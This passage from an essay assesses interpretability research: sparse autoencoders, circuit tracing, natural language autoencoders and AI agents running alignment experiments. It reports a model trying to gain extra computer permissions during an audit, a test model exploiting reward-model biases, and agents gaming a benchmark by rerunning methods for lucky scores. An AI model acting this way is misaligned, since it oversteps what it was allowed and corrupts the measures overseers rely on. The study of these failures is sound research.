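In a May 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized interpretability more broadly, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent" and urging the field to put fewer resources into mechanistic work. One of their arguments didn't depend on how SAEs turned out. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a kilobyte. If a description that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A short description also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

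Researchers could have weighed this argument in 2023, so it is a fair criticism of their choices then. It is a good reason to doubt that anyone will explain a whole model, but a short explanation of one strange behaviour can still reveal a fault in the training data. Hendrycks and Hiscott would have put more effort into representation engineering, though the closely related steering vectors also did much worse than prompting on AxBench. Moving everyone to representation engineering in 2023 might just have concentrated too many researchers on a different method.

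Potts (2025) argued the opposite in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, saying that the field's success stories were multiplying quickly. Neither side estimated what the same researchers would have achieved elsewhere, which is the comparison needed to judge whether their effort was wasted.

CCS attracted dozens of interested people, but serious tests appeared within a year, so the wasted effort was modest. Developers still use RLHF, so it is hard to call the work on it wasted. Researchers may have done too little work on individual neurons. If the recent results hold up, they missed several years in which they could have traced circuits through neurons without first paying to train dictionaries.

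### What came out of the SAE boom

Some of the benefits came from the comparisons themselves. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes did on a task as complex as recognising harmful intent. Anyone could have trained a linear probe on the same prompts without an SAE. But the team ran the experiment to find out whether SAEs were worthwhile, and might otherwise have taken longer to notice how well probes worked.

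SAEs also led researchers to things they hadn't been looking for. DeepMind's team mentions the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. A probe trained on labelled data can test for this, but researchers got the idea from an SAE. Astral Codex Ten describes another example, from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was using, and latents for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. When researchers suppressed these latents, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using the same concepts to hold back. A steering vector for "security risk" might have shown this too, but someone would have had to think of making one.

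#### Circuit tracing

The most direct descendant of SAEs is a method for tracing how a model reaches an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a large transcoder to imitate a model's MLPs using features (their word for latents), only a small number of which are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used up to 30 million features. They then calculated how much each active feature on a given prompt contributed to later features and to the answer, and removed the weak connections. This typically cut the number of features and other parts to examine to a tenth, while reducing the explained share of the behaviour by only 20%.

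In one example, a small model completed the abbreviation in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths started from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and led through features for each word's first letter. But when the team replaced the model's MLPs entirely with the transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The team had left out easy prompts, so this figure was lower than it would be on ordinary text.

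Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the tools for open models. Participants in the company's fellowship had built this version with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia reports that several other groups have since built their own.

Circuit tracing grew out of work on SAEs, but it may not have needed the SAE boom. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers could keep most of the procedure and replace the transcoder with ordinary neurons, though they found the transcoder made circuits easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues later traced small circuits through neurons. SAEs probably led to the method sooner, partly by giving researchers units they were willing to trace. But if the field had kept working on neurons, it might have developed a less compute-intensive version at about the same time.

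#### Natural Language Autoencoders

A newer method keeps the SAE's aim of reconstructing activations but replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. One receives an activation **h** and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing **ĥ**. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the error ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² small, while the second learns to reconstruct more accurately. The team measures success by the share of variation explained:

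share explained = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the average error is 0.3 and the average squared distance is 1, the share is 0.7. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The error does not measure whether the text is readable, so the team first trained the describing copy on summaries written by Claude. In early experiments without this step, some runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

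The descriptions helped solve a problem during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker long before it began its answer, so the team looked for faulty training data. They found examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

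In a more controlled test, AI agents investigated the model from Anthropic's auditing game, which had strange habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned about supposed biases in reward models from an invented research paper and was exploiting them. Agents with the new method could identify this cause without seeing any training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because its two copies started from the model under investigation, which had been trained on text about the invented paper, whereas the SAE was trained only on general text.

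The descriptions also contain many false details, so the team trusts repeated themes more than single claims. They take a lot of compute too. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Each activation then needs a description of around 500 tokens, which rules out doing this for every token of a long conversation.

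Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents its method as a fix for a weakness of SAEs and circuit graphs, whose outputs "don't speak for themselves". SAEs also helped to check the method's descriptions of activations. But the idea evidently didn't depend on years of SAE research. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed a similar design in 2023, before the SAE boom peaked, and another researcher, Chalnev, developed a closely related method while the Anthropic team was developing theirs. It's uncertain whether the idea would have worked in 2023, since it needs language models that can learn to describe their own activations.

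People also moved between the two methods. Subhash Kantamneni led the study that tested SAE probes on 113 tasks and then became one of the three lead authors of the new paper. DeepMind's team says that interpretability researchers' skills, such as designing careful tests of why a model behaved as it did, have transferred well to other safety problems. This is a benefit, but it only weakly justifies the amount spent on SAEs, since researchers could have learned most of the same skills by studying neurons or probes.

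| By-product | Did it need the SAE boom? |
|---|---|
| Recognition that linear probes are strong | No, though the boom prompted the test |
| Unexpected findings inside models | Partly, since SAEs suggested where to look |
| Circuit tracing | Probably not, though it might have come later |
| Natural Language Autoencoders | Probably not, as someone proposed the idea in 2023 |
| Skills and experienced people | No, but the boom brought in more people |

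Given these results, it is wrong to call the SAE years lost. But the results don't justify a year of work on reconstruction scores, because researchers could have gotten most of them even if they had tested SAEs earlier.

### When AI agents can run the trials

The trade-off changes if trying a method takes little effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave ten alignment problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, to teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

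For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across several tests. With shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0, so a method that made no progress on one test couldn't score well. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten problems. Their best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen.

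For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chips, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $128, while one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200.

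Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Even so, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so the researchers' choice of direction added little on these problems.

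Agents that are cheap to run don't automatically explore widely. Within each problem, they tended to converge on one approach, following the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the team accepted only unusual proposals, the resulting method did much better in conversations testing for power-seeking but worse in those testing for sycophancy. Researchers who want variety may therefore have to require it, and it won't always improve the results.

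Agents could clearly improve the timing of tests. Comparing a new method with simple baselines on a hundred datasets is tedious for people, but agents could do it within days of the first paper. Researchers would then have little excuse for working on a method for a year before checking whether it beats a linear probe. But agents can also exploit weak tests. Of the 1,601 methods in the study, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 as cheating, and in most of those cases an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

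The advantage also depends on having a good measure of success. In an earlier study, agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, which Anthropic took as a sign that automating this kind of research was already practical. The Decoder reported that the gains then vanished in production. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warn that unknown or rare failures may have no benchmark. Several of the hopes behind SAEs were similarly hard to benchmark, including a complete list of a model's concepts and proof that it has no hidden aim. If agents make only measurable work easier, a larger share of research may go to problems that already have good tests, while people still have to do the slow work of judging whether an explanation of a model is true.
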